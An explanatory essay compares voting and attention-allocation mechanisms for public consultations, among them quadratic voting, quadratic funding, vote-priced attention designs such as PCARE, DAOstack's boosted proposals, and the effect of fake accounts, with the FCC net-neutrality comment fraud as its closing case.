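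People do not all have the same chance of changing the result. If the public favours a plan on balance, each supporter has little reason to spend much, and the winning margin stays roughly constant however large the crowd is. In some cases, an opponent with nearly the largest possible stake will then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The theorem still holds because such opponents are rare, with the probability that a crowd of N contains one roughly proportional to 1/N.

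The assumption that people's stakes are independent is a more practical worry, since everyone who uses a wheelchair has the same problem with the kerb. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to choices among several options, but warns that the result can fail when preferences are correlated, the group is small or people coordinate. The proof also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everybody, so Eguia and colleagues do not propose the mechanism as the main way for citizens of unequal wealth to settle ideological questions.

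### Credits instead of money

Giving everyone the same number of credits stops the rich from buying more votes, but it also changes what the votes measure. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a version in which credits have no use outside the vote. People who pay for votes with money buy few if they hardly care, because they would rather keep the money, but they have no reason to keep credits that expire. On a single yes-or-no question, everyone would therefore spend all 100 credits on ten votes for their preferred side, which is the same as ordinary majority rule.

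When there are several questions, credits show how one person's concerns compare with each other, but not with another person's. If Ben would quite like a bench and cares about nothing else on the list, he casts ten votes for it. Ewa, who can't get into the shops, casts only nine for the kerb because she also has two minor concerns.

Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results for money carry over to large groups with fixed budgets, because each person's payment becomes so small that any budget would cover it. But people pay so little in those models because they value the money they keep. Lalley and Weyl (2018) address this by letting people save credits for later votes. Their approach assumes many decisions, each too small to matter much to anyone's total. A council that consults residents every month could come close to meeting that assumption, but a one-off national consultation could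 not.

A different defence of the fixed budget, which needs no theorem, is that it gives everyone an equal say and lets them decide where to use it. Nobody has to judge whether Ewa suffers more than Ben. That is a reasonable idea of fairness, though it doesn't guarantee that the most serious problem gets the most votes.

### What people do with their credits

The best-known political use was in Colorado in 2019, when the Democratic majority caucus in the state House used voice credits to help allocate $40 million. Eguia and colleagues cite a *Colorado Sun* headline that put the requests at $120 million. The case resembles a slate because legislators had far more proposals than they could fund. It shows that politicians will use the method for a real decision, but we can't tell from a single vote whether an ordinary ballot would have produced different priorities.

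Surveys offer a more direct test of what the votes measure. RadicalxChange argues that answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" cluster at the extremes because people gain by exaggerating. Lalley and Weyl wrote in 2018 that the first studies of quadratic voting in polls had found significant improvements over existing methods. However, a limited budget of credits will spread answers out whether or not it makes them more accurate, because nobody has enough credits to rate everything as vital. A convincing comparison would have to check answers from both methods against something people do, such as giving money or time to a cause.

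Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared quadratic voting with storable votes, a simpler system that gives people one regular vote on each question and a bonus vote to use where they like. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and infrastructure bonds. Each person voted on all four and divided 100 points among them by importance. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two systems.

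They simplified quadratic voting so nobody had to calculate squares. A participant could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. These weights are close to those in quadratic voting with four credits, where spending all four on one proposition gives two votes and splitting them evenly between two gives about 1.4 votes on each.

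Both systems produced the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated ones from their participants. They scored each system on a scale where 0 per cent is as good as tossing a coin and 100 per cent means that the side with more importance points always wins. With both groups of participants combined, and averaged over three models of how people vote, the results were:

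| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those with a worse overall result than majority voting | – | 14% | 13% |

Quadratic voting let minorities win about twice as often as storable votes did, usually with a small overall gain. The differences in average score are not statistically significant. The benchmark also slightly favours budget-based systems, because it gives every participant the same 100 points, whether their concerns are mild or desperate.

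When the simulations used participants' actual choices under quadratic voting, 36 per cent of those in which a minority won had a worse overall result than majority voting would have produced. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heaviest vote, although their own importance points implied that only 24 per cent should have.

One objection to quadratic voting is that it favours people who understand it. Earlier surveys used special software and a training video. Mistakes can lose people votes. Someone with three equal concerns who puts all 100 credits on one gets ten votes, instead of about 17 spread over the three. In simulations by Casella and Sanchez, quadratic voting still beat majority voting on average when people voted at random half the time. Results also improved when they added a regular vote on each proposition. But random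 mistakes tend to cancel out. If people with less education or less time made more mistakes than others, they would lose influence.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked how people feel about quadratic voting. On their platform, Inclusive.AI, 114 US internet users discussed an AI model's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. After talking to a chatbot and then to each other, participants voted on four options: leave the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. Under each method, members of some groups had equal numbers of tokens, while in other groups a fifth of the people held four-fifths of the tokens.

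Giving more facts attracted the largest average share of people's tokens in all four conditions, from 33 to 43 per cent, and the other three options ranked in the same order each time. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes, but their evidence about perceptions is clearer. Quadratic voting added about half a point, on a five-point scale, to participants' trust that the process wouldn't produce an unexpected outcome. Average ratings of the overall process ranged only from 3.89 to 4.17, and the highest came from people using quadratic voting with unequal tokens. Each condition had at most 30 people, and some participants found the process complicated.

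### From one decision to a slate

A slate is harder to choose than a yes-or-no answer because the statements compete for places. Eguia and colleagues study the closest case. In their system, people can buy votes for or against each option, and an option's chance of winning rises with its net votes. In a large enough group, the option with the highest total value almost certainly wins. This result depends on votes against. Without them, people may put all their votes on the two options they expect to lead, and a better option can lose because nobody expects it to win.

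That theorem picks one winner. An earlier version of the work, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues' *A New Consensus Protocol*, also proves that the vote totals rank the options from most to least valued. Yet the top three options in a correct ranking may still be a poor slate. Take the 100 residents from before: 60 want the closure, trees and benches, 35 want deliveries and parking, and five want only the kerb. If each splits 100 credits equally among the statements they approve, the totals are:

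| Statement | Votes per supporter | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, trees, benches (each) | 5.8 | 346 |
| Deliveries, parking (each) | 7.1 | 247 |
| Kerb | 10 | 50 |

The group of 60 fills all three places, just as it did when the council counted approvals, so the slate again violates justified representation. Quadratic voting helps the kerb statement a little, because its five supporters would now beat a statement backed by 49 people who spend one credit each. But the rule doesn't guarantee any group a share of the places.

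The 35 can get a place for deliveries if they all abandon parking and spend their 100 credits each on deliveries. That gives them 350 votes, just ahead of 346, but the council would then see no support for parking. If someone had submitted the deliveries statement in two wordings and the 35 split their credits evenly between them, each version would get 247 votes and both would lose. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner, but only if people keep their other votes the same. Someone who has spent their whole budget can't support the copy without taking votes from something else.

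A vote for a statement far above or below the cut-off is wasted, so people also have to guess which statements will be close to it. Suppose Ewa thinks that a vote for the benches is five times as likely to matter as a vote for the kerb or the trees. Her best choice is then about eight votes for the benches, five for the kerb and two for the trees. Her ballot would wrongly suggest that she cares most about the benches.

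Goodman and Porter (2021) make a related objection in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* They point out that the original proposal relies on all voters sharing the same knowledge of how likely anyone is to be decisive, while members of special interest groups apparently share no knowledge among themselves. Lalley and Weyl answer that, in a large crowd, almost everyone's chance of being decisive on a given question is nearly the same. This is a good answer for a referendum, but it doesn't help with a slate, where the same person compares statements close to the cut-off with others that have no chance. An operator could hide the running totals to make guessing harder, though organised groups would still know more than individuals about how their members planned to vote.

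### Dividing an hour

If the council divided time instead of choosing a fixed number of statements, there would be no cut-off to guess. Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) propose in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, suggests one way to do it. People contribute to projects they value, and a sponsor tops up each project until it has:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

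where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If one person gives £100, the project gets £100. If 100 people give £1 each, it gets £10,000, of which the sponsor pays £9,900.

The reasoning is similar to that for quadratic voting. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, an extra pound from someone who has given c pounds raises the project's funding by about S/√c pounds. That person stops giving when their own benefit from one more pound of funding falls to √c/S. Across all contributors, these benefits add up to S/S, or 1, so the last pound spent on the project is worth exactly one pound to the contributors combined. This is the standard test of whether a public good has the right amount of funding.

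To divide an hour of speaking time, the council could let people contribute credits, apply the formula and scale the results to add up to 60 minutes. It could do the same with space on a screen. Here is how the 100 residents' contributions would divide the hour under this formula and two simpler ones:

| Time in proportion to | Closure, trees, benches (each) | Deliveries, parking (each) | Kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
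| Credits | 12 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Votes (square roots of credits) | 13.1 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Quadratic funding | 14.8 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 19 seconds |

Quadratic funding gives 5 per cent of the residents half of 1 per cent of the time. The final squaring in its formula favours broad support, which makes sense when a sponsor is correcting for people giving too little to things that benefit everyone. A council trying to hear about problems it has missed would want a rule closer to the opposite.

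One advantage of the quadratic funding formula over dividing time by votes is that a group can't gain time by splitting its credits among several wordings of the same issue. If the five residents submit the kerb issue in four wordings and each spends 25 credits on each wording, each resident casts five votes per wording and 20 in total, twice as many as before. Dividing time by votes would nearly double their time. Under quadratic funding their time stays the same, because the square of each wording's vote total is a quarter of the original square. But both methods give credits more weight when they are spread across more people, so anyone who could split their credits among fake accounts would gain.

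The proof that quadratic funding is efficient also assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost when the sponsor has too little money. Attention is normally limited in this way, because an extra minute for the kerb has to come from another topic. Ewa would therefore vote according to how much better a minute on the kerb is than the average minute she would otherwise get. She would want to vote against topics she values less than average, but no topic can have less than zero minutes. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) identifies the same obstacle for lotteries, where no quadratic scheme can avoid some distortion because chances can't be negative and must add up to one.

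### When people don't yet know what matters

In Lalley and Weyl's model, voters know their stakes before they vote. In a deliberation, people may discover what they care about by reading what others wrote. A resident who has never noticed the kerb won't spend a credit on it, but might spend 50 after reading Ewa's statement. Quadratic voting measures how much people care when they vote, but part of the reason for putting a statement on the slate is to make them aware of something new.

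The council could hold the vote at the end, or let people move their credits until the consultation closes. Either would help, but people would still have learned only from the statements they saw, and some other rule would have had to select those statements.

Credits also measure how much people care about a topic, not how useful it would be for the council to hear about it. Residents who want the street closed may spend most of their credits on a demand that councillors already know well. A platform could ask residents to spend credits on what the council most needs to hear, but residents would then have to judge what councillors know, and many would probably still vote for the outcome they want.

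Sometimes the question is partly factual, such as whether a ramp or a lowered kerb would work better for wheelchairs. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows that in such cases quadratic voting can do worse than charging the same price for every vote, because well-informed people may cast fewer votes. In the simplest version of the paper's model, two voters want the same thing, and a tie leads to the wrong choice.

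Suppose an engineer is right 90 per cent of the time and a neighbour 60 per cent, and that the right choice is worth 10 credits to each. If the neighbour has cast one vote, the engineer needs two to prevail. Prevailing would raise the chance of the right choice by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 credits to the engineer. The engineer would cast two votes at one credit each, but at the quadratic price they cost 4 credits, so the engineer casts none and the group relies on the neighbour's judgement. They could also settle into a better pattern, in which the engineer casts one vote and the neighbour none, but the quadratic price doesn't rule out the worse one.

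Charging for votes isn't always an improvement. Benhaim and colleagues show that with three equally well-informed voters, neither price beats giving everyone one vote.

Their result doesn't affect the case for quadratic voting when people differ only in what they want. The result also depends on credits having another use, since an engineer whose credits were about to expire would lose nothing by voting. On a platform with hundreds of statements, credits always have another use. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) proposes that people first pool what they know through bets or a prediction market, then express their preferences in a vote with quadratic payments. Bets need an outcome that someone can check later. The council would have one for a kerb it had rebuilt, but not for most of the problems it decided to ignore.

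A remedy that uses fewer credits is to let people talk, which the voters Benhaim and colleagues describe can't do. The engineer could explain in a short statement why the ramp would be too steep. The neighbour might then change sides without either of them spending more credits, but only after seeing the statement.

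## What happens when being heard costs votes?

Under quadratic voting, people spend credits to vote but not to be heard. An engineer who wants to warn the town about a ramp can post a statement for free, but so can everyone else. Vote-priced attention instead requires people to spend credits on being heard that they could have used to vote. A resident who feels strongly enough can use credits to get a place in front of the council, but will then have less say in the vote.

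The main proposal of this kind is PCARE (Plural Community Asset Resource Exchange), which Ohlhaver (2025) introduced in *Community Currencies*. It gives a community two linked currencies. The first is transferable, and members use it to trade and to pay for attention. The second is a stake that gives its holder influence over decisions, and members can neither transfer nor withdraw it. Both currencies have the same unit of account, so members have to trade off attention against influence.

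Ohlhaver treats attention and influence as the two sides of power, because what people attend to determines what information they have, and influence gives them control over what happens. According to Epicenter's *Puja Ohlhaver*, the summary of a podcast interview, power is now distributed like wealth, with a few people holding most of it. Ohlhaver wants it to be distributed like height, with most people near the middle.

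The irrevocable stake addresses a problem in some online organisations, where people can buy votes, use them and then sell them. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote and manage shared money through software on a blockchain, and votes usually come with tokens that anyone can buy. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a user who held many tokens in the lending service Aave just long enough to vote on two proposals, whose approval harmed the service's stability. Some DAOs now make voters lock up their tokens for a time. Nine of those in the study also give more voting power for longer locks, and that power shrinks as the release date approaches. Under PCARE, a buyer couldn't sell after voting, because the stake would never be returned.

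### How a community could charge for attention

Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, builds on PCARE in a more detailed design for online communities. A request for attention goes through four steps:

1. The platform checks that the request comes from a distinct human, who can still appear under a pseudonym.
2. It sets a price that depends on the type of request and how busy the community is. A reply in a quiet thread is free. Posting in a high-reach channel, sending mass messages or asking for human review costs tokens.
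3. It takes the member's record into account along with the payment. Members in good standing may get cheaper access, while those with recent sanctions may face higher prices or tighter limits.
4. It destroys the payment, puts it in a common fund, spends it on moderators or returns part of it. Someone who appeals against a moderation decision pays a small deposit and gets it back if the appeal succeeds.

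To gain influence, a member locks tokens into a stake, and the design suggests that the number of votes should be the square root of the tokens locked:

votes = √(tokens staked)

Staking 100 tokens gives 10 votes, and staking 400 gives 20. The community can take away part of a holder's stake if they abuse the power it gives them.

Makridis's rule prices votes as quadratic voting does. But voting doesn't use up a stake, so members don't divide it among issues as they would voice credits, and it gives them the same weight on every question. Their votes would therefore reveal less about which issues matter most to them, and the council would learn this mainly from what they pay to say.

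The two designs also differ in that Ohlhaver's stake is irrevocable, whereas Makridis lets members withdraw theirs after a delay. Under Makridis's design, a member could vote with a full stake this year, then withdraw it and use it to get a hearing next year, but anyone who gets the hearing first has fewer votes from then on. The loss of votes would therefore fall mainly on people who need to speak before a decision.

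### A hearing now or votes later

In a hypothetical example, the council gives each resident 100 tokens and charges 36 for a place on the slate. In a later vote on the shopping street, each resident's number of votes is the square root of the tokens they have left. A resident who buys a place keeps 64 tokens and has eight votes instead of ten.

Ewa wants the kerb fixed. Nobody else has mentioned it, so it won't be on the ballot unless she tells the councillors. Suppose that telling them gives it a 50 per cent chance of being added. If it is added, its chance of winning is 20 per cent plus one percentage point for each vote she casts. Ana wants the weekend closure, which is already on the ballot and which everyone has heard about. Its chance of winning is 40 per cent plus one point for each of Ana's votes, and another speech in its favour would add one point.

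| | Votes left | Chance of getting what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ewa buys a hearing | 8 | 50% × 28% = 14% |
| Ewa keeps her tokens | 10 | 0% |
| Ana buys a hearing | 8 | 40% + 8% + 1% = 49% |
| Ana keeps her tokens | 10 | 40% + 10% = 50% |

Ewa should give up votes to be heard, and Ana should not. The idea is attractive mainly because, unlike quadratic voting, it gives people with familiar arguments a reason to stay quiet and save their votes, which leaves places for people with something new to say.

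The result depends on how much another speech is worth. If Ana could raise the closure's chances by three points by speaking, she would give up votes to speak too, and so would many of the people who agree with her. On a close and bitter question, campaigners may well think that repeating a familiar argument is worth more than two votes. The slate would then fill with the same statements as before, and Ewa would have to offer more votes than the campaigners to be heard.

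### Spam, and what the price reveals

Charging for places on the slate would reduce spam. At 36 tokens each, a resident with 100 tokens can buy only two, however many statements an AI delegate could write. Makridis would also require each AI agent to act under a credential from a verified person or organisation, with a fixed budget, a limited task and an expiry date. Anyone who deployed many agents would have to pay for the attention they used and could lose standing if they broke the rules. *Community Currencies* suggests that such currencies could help AI systems take account of social context, and Ohlhaver also spoke about context-sensitive agents in a May 2026 talk, *Attention is All We Have*.

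But having to spend almost anything to be heard, whether votes, money or time, would deter spam. So would a limit of two statements per person, which is simpler to explain. Both approaches need a reliable way to tell people apart. Makridis also wants basic participation to stay free. That is a sensible protection, but easily produced text would still pile up in the free channels, and people who couldn't spend enough for a more prominent place would have to compete with it.

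Requiring people to give up votes, rather than something else, to be heard has to be justified by what it shows about how much they care. Someone who gives up a fifth of their votes to raise an issue has made a sacrifice, so councillors might reasonably take more notice than if that person had only called the issue vital.

However, how much someone loses by giving up votes depends on what those votes were worth to them. Ewa might give up two votes because the kerb matters enormously to her, or because she expects the closure to win whatever she does and has no other use for them. A developer who wants publicity for a building project and doesn't care about the street would lose nothing by giving up every vote. A resident who cares deeply about several decisions would lose a lot by giving up the same number. Like voice credits, the number of votes people give up can't show whose problem is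 more serious.

### Who can afford to be heard

Members can transfer the tokens that pay for attention, so wealthy members can still buy some extra attention, as Makridis accepts. The design mainly stops them from quickly turning money into control, because influence requires a stake that they can't sell and might lose.

The square root helps with control, but it makes hearings cheaper for the rich when the price is measured in votes. Here is what the same 36-token hearing costs three residents who start with different amounts:

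| Tokens at the start | Votes without a hearing | Votes after a hearing | Votes given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 400 | 20 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

The poorest resident has to choose between speaking and voting, while the richest can speak and still keep nearly all their votes. If votes rose in direct proportion to tokens, each of the three residents would give up the same number of votes to speak, but the richest would have 11 times as many votes as the poorest, rather than just over three times. So a community that uses this formula has to choose between limiting the power of wealth in the vote and having everyone give up the same number of votes to speak.

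Giving everyone an equal number of tokens and banning transfers could avoid the problem. But then members couldn't use the currency to trade with one another, which is half of what Ohlhaver designed it for. They also couldn't pool it, so five residents who need the kerb fixed could no longer contribute seven or eight tokens each towards a single hearing.

Creating a separate local currency doesn't remove inequality by itself. *Transforming or Reproducing an Unequal Economy* (Barinaga, 2019) reports a six-month study of Málaga Común, a community currency in southern Spain in which members extend credit to one another. Members differed in how much they could offer and obtain, and the causes of inequality in the ordinary economy carried over into the scheme. Málaga Común didn't sell attention or votes, so this is indirect evidence. But if PCARE members earn tokens by doing things for other people,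 those with little spare time or poor health will probably earn fewer, though they may have more to tell the council.

People who share a new concern have a related problem, because they may not have found each other yet, let alone saved up any votes. In a proposal for social media, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) suggest subsidising emerging communities and citizens until they can pay. Makridis suggests basic allowances, rebates and a modest income for members in good standing.

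A general allowance wouldn't help much if the number of places is fixed. Suppose a thousand residents compete for ten places, and the council gives everyone another 36 tokens. The price of a place will rise until only ten residents are willing to pay it. Ewa would benefit a little, because her tokens would grow by a larger proportion than those of richer residents, but she might still be unable to afford a place. A subsidy only for emerging groups would help more, but whoever decided which groups were emerging would control part of the agenda.

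### What minorities give up

Charging tokens for a hearing may also be hardest on small groups, because a group gives up the same number of votes for one speech whatever its size. Suppose 60 residents want the closure and have 100 tokens each. If one of them buys a hearing on behalf of the others, the group's total falls from 600 votes to 598, a loss of 0.3 per cent. If one of five residents who need the kerb fixed does the same, their total falls from 50 to 48, a loss of 4 per cent. A resident with a problem that nobody else shares loses 2 of 10 votes, or 20 per cent.

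Each hearing also takes more votes than the last. If Ewa requests a second hearing, on broken street lights for example, she goes from eight votes to 5.3 and doesn't have enough for a third. Residents whose needs the council already knows still have all ten. Over several years, the people officials most often overlook could end up with the fewest votes because they kept having to explain themselves.

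A good reply is that the five residents lose little by giving up some of their 50 votes, which were never going to beat 600, and a hearing gives them a chance to change people's minds. A permanent minority may be glad to exchange votes it can't win with for a hearing. On this view, the arrangement is better for the five than ordinary majority rule, which gives them votes but doesn't guarantee them a hearing.

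The reply works best when the votes concern only the matter at hand. In Makridis's design, influence means power over the community's rules, including the standards for moderation, the choice of reviewers and how much influence members must spend to be heard. Members who spend influence to speak would gradually lose their say over that amount, while members who rarely needed to spend any could vote to raise it.

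Refunds might reduce the problem. Makridis already proposes returning the deposit after a successful appeal, and a council could likewise return Ewa's 36 tokens if she told it something it hadn't known. Only people who repeated familiar demands would then lose votes for good. But councillors would decide what counted as new, and they might be slow to admit that they hadn't known about a problem they should have fixed.

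### Paying people to find neglected ideas

An older design from BrightID, a project that tries to verify that each account belongs to a different person, uses rewards as well as prices. In *Attention Streams of BrightID*, people put tokens behind options they think deserve attention. In each time cycle, backers earn new shares in an option according to how many tokens they have in it. Anyone who backs the option later pays a fee to its existing backers.

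In the document's example, the fee is 20 per cent and each token earns one new share per cycle. A and B each put in ten tokens and have ten shares by the second cycle. C then puts in 20 tokens and pays a fee of four, which A and B split. In the third cycle, A and B each have 12 tokens and earn 12 more shares, bringing each to 22. C has 16 tokens left and receives 16 shares. C contributed twice as much as A but has fewer shares, because A found the option first.

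The design therefore gives people a financial reason to look for good ideas that others have missed, and it lets people with little money keep an idea visible if they find it early. This partly answers the complaint that new concerns start with little money behind them. But early backers make money only if others follow, so the design rewards predicting what will become popular. If only five people will ever need the kerb, they can keep their tokens behind it for years and earn nothing, and an investor seeking a profit would choose the benches.

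Attention Streams also lacks PCARE's central trade-off between being heard and voting, because the same tokens draw attention to an option and measure its support. To limit the power of large holders, a community can measure support by adding up the square roots of the backers' shares. Attention Streams acknowledges that fake accounts and collusion could then create an illusion of broad support. It also describes a low-stakes pilot in which listeners would rank the songs of Jonathan Mann, who writes one every day, in categories such as happiest and funniest.

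### Evidence from communities that tried something similar

There seems to be no published trial of PCARE, and Makridis leaves testing the attention currency to future research. In 2024, RadicalxChange tried a community currency called Edges in two "pop-up villages", temporary gatherings where people live together. RadicalxChange's *Plural Money* describes the broader idea as using local currencies to buy shared assets, with taxes on transfers and exits to keep value in the community. This partly resembles Ohlhaver's cost of exit, but it doesn't test whether people will give up votes to be heard.

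The closest precedent is DAOstack, which operated from 2019 to 2023 as a platform for running DAOs. It also used two separate units. Members drew attention to proposals with a transferable token called GEN and voted with a unit called reputation. Normally a proposal needed the support of more than half of all members. People could bet GEN on whether it would pass, and if enough of them backed it, the software "boosted" it. A boosted proposal needed only a majority of those who voted. Anyone who bet correctly won tokens from those who bet incorrectly.

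DAOstack's system is an attention market, but betting didn't use up voting power. If anything, successful speakers gained it. DAOstack's *Holographic Consensus Explainer* lists a setting that rewards members with extra reputation, for example 500 units, when a proposal they submitted passes. DAOstack therefore offers some evidence on whether people will pay to direct attention, but none on whether they will give up votes to do so.

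*A Scalable Voting System*, a study by Youssef Faqir-Rhazoui, Javier Arroyo and Samer Hassan, examined 22 DAOs on the platform with about 6,000 users. *Holographic Consensus*, a summary from Hassan's research group P2P Models, reports that members submitted 1,085 proposals, cast 4,617 votes and placed 2,017 bets. Most boosted proposals passed. In DAOs with 23 or fewer members, proposals that nobody boosted often passed too, so the bets predicted results better in large groups. The researchers concluded that the system seemed to help large communities make decisions.

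The success of boosted proposals is weaker evidence than it appears, because boosting made them easier to pass. Even if the bets had been random, boosted proposals should have done better than others. People also made money by predicting the vote correctly, so they had reason to back proposals that were already popular. A bettor who thought the kerb was the most important issue in town but expected it to lose would have had to bet against it to make money.

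*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) traces the history of a platform that raised $30 million in 66 seconds but eventually failed. Most of its 92 organisations were small and short-lived. Davó and colleagues found that its decision-making system worked but the economic incentives behind it were ineffective. The six core users they interviewed described power imbalances that came from tokens and reputation, and a voting system that was innovative but hampered by cost and complexity. In a 60-day trial with about 5,000 members of another project, few people voted and many proposals failed to win a majority.

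Some of this has little to do with pricing attention. DAOstack ran on an immature blockchain that charged a fee for each action, and competitors later let people vote for free. A council could avoid those fees by running a token system on an ordinary database. Low participation would be harder to avoid, since only about 8 per cent of DAOstack's users accounted for the activity that P2P Models describes. If residents took part at that rate, a small minority would set how many tokens everyone else had to spend to be heard.

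## What can fake and rented identities do to each rule?

When few people take part in a consultation, a few dozen extra accounts can decide what the council reads. Every rule described so far works as intended only if each account belongs to a different person, who controls it. A sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many participants, breaks that assumption. How much the attacker gains depends on the selection rule and on whether each new account comes with votes or credits.

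### Splitting one budget, or getting another

Suppose a developer has 100 voice credits and spends them all on one statement. Under quadratic voting that buys ten votes. If the developer spreads the credits over four accounts, each has 25 credits and casts five votes, which makes 20. For a budget of B credits and m accounts:

votes = m × √(B/m) = √(m × B)

Using m accounts therefore multiplies the developer's votes by √m. With one credit in each of 100 accounts, the developer can cast 100 votes for one credit each and avoid the rising price altogether.

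To split a budget, the developer has to be able to buy credits or move them between accounts. A council can prevent this by giving every account 100 credits and banning transfers. But then each fake account brings 100 new credits, which helps the developer more than splitting did. Here are the total votes in each case, with a price of one credit per vote for comparison:

| Accounts | Quadratic price, 100 credits split | Quadratic price, 100 new credits each | One credit per vote, 100 credits split | One credit per vote, 100 new credits each |
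|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

A linear price makes splitting credits among accounts pointless, because 100 credits buy 100 votes however many accounts hold them. But it gives no protection when each account comes with free credits. Four accounts then have four times the influence of one under either price, as they would if each account had one vote.

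Quadratic funding is more exposed, because the sponsor's money is at stake. Someone who splits a £100 contribution across 100 accounts makes the sponsor add £9,900, as if 100 people had given £1 each.

Splitting also undoes the trade-off between being heard and keeping votes in vote-priced attention, if votes are the square root of tokens. A resident with 100 tokens who spends 36 on a hearing should have eight votes left instead of ten. If she divides the remaining 64 tokens equally among four accounts, each account has four votes, so she has 16 in total, more than the ten of a neighbour who saved all 100 tokens in one account.

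### Rules that charge nothing

In the example of the council that will read ten statements, 60 people approve one set of ten and 40 approve another. If the council picks the statements with the most approvals, someone with 61 fake accounts can fill all ten places, but with 59 they get none.

The harmonic score, which gives each group less credit for every further statement it wins, is less brittle. A proportional rule like this limits a large attack to its share of the places. Against 61 fake accounts, the group of 60 keeps four places, the group of 40 keeps two and the attacker gets four. But the rule also makes small attacks worthwhile, because 11 fake accounts are enough to win one place, and they would win none under a simple count.

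The same holds for justified representation. With n real participants, k places and f fake accounts that all approve the same statement, the fake accounts have a claim to a place once they make up 1/k of the total:

f ≥ (n + f)/k, which means f ≥ n/(k − 1)

In a consultation with 10,000 real participants and ten places, that takes 1,112 fake accounts. Half the places would take 10,000.

Small groups of real people are the easiest to displace. When the council chose three statements for 100 residents, only the coverage score selected the statement about the kerb, which had five supporters. Six fake accounts asking for a car wash would displace it.

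Under a bridging rule, the attacker needs accounts that appear to belong to the other side. In the earlier example, the closure had 95 per cent approval in a group of 60 and 10 per cent in a group of 40, for a score of 0.095, and the benches scored 0.36. Suppose 20 fake accounts vote like the group of 40 on everything except the closure, which they approve. Approval in that group rises to 24 out of 60, or 40 per cent, and the closure's score rises to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The benches still score 0.36, so the town's most divisive statement now ranks first.

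Lotteries have no threshold at all. Someone with 25 of the 125 accounts in a draw gets two of ten places on average.

### What a rule would have to give up

It is possible to design a voting rule that nobody can exploit with extra accounts, but the result is barely a voting rule. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out every possibility in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008). He considered rules that take people's rankings, ignore who cast which one, treat all the options alike and pick a winner, perhaps partly by chance. He then required that nobody ever gains by casting extra votes, and that nobody ever does better by staying at home. Every rule that qualifies works like this:

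1. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, it picks an option at random.
2. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one, that option wins.
3. If even one voter disagrees, it tosses a coin between the two.

Suppose 99 residents rank benches first, trees second and the statue third, and one resident ranks them in reverse. The voters disagree about every pair, so each option wins with a probability of one in three. If the one resident adopts the others' ranking, the benches still win only two times in three, because the rule might draw the trees and the statue.

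This rules out majority voting and any other rule that depends on how many people are on each side. Conitzer's theorem is about choosing one winner from rankings, so it doesn't strictly cover slates, but they face the same difficulty because a rule that gives more weight to 60 supporters than to 40 also gives more weight to 60 accounts than to 40.

The theorem assumes that extra accounts are free. Liad Wagman and Conitzer dropped that assumption in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008). With two options and a cost for each additional vote, they found a rule under which nobody gains by cheating and which almost always picks the majority's choice when the electorate is large. So an identity check can be imperfect as long as it makes an extra account cost more than it is worth to the person who wants it. When groups can share the cost, the best rule that withstands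 them picks the majority's choice far less reliably.

### From 18 million comments to 85

Most public consultations don't check identity. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. As Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press, the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

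A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million fake comments on net neutrality. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead, according to Common Dreams (2021). The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, but that investigators found no evidence that the broadband firms knew directly of the fraud.

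The other side also submitted fake comments, which cost less to produce. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them. An official who counted comments for and against would mostly have measured how much effort each side put into faking them.

People have done all of this without language models, but AI can word each letter differently. Officials can easily group 10,000 copies of one letter and treat them as a single campaign, whereas 10,000 differently worded letters look like they came from 10,000 people writing separately.

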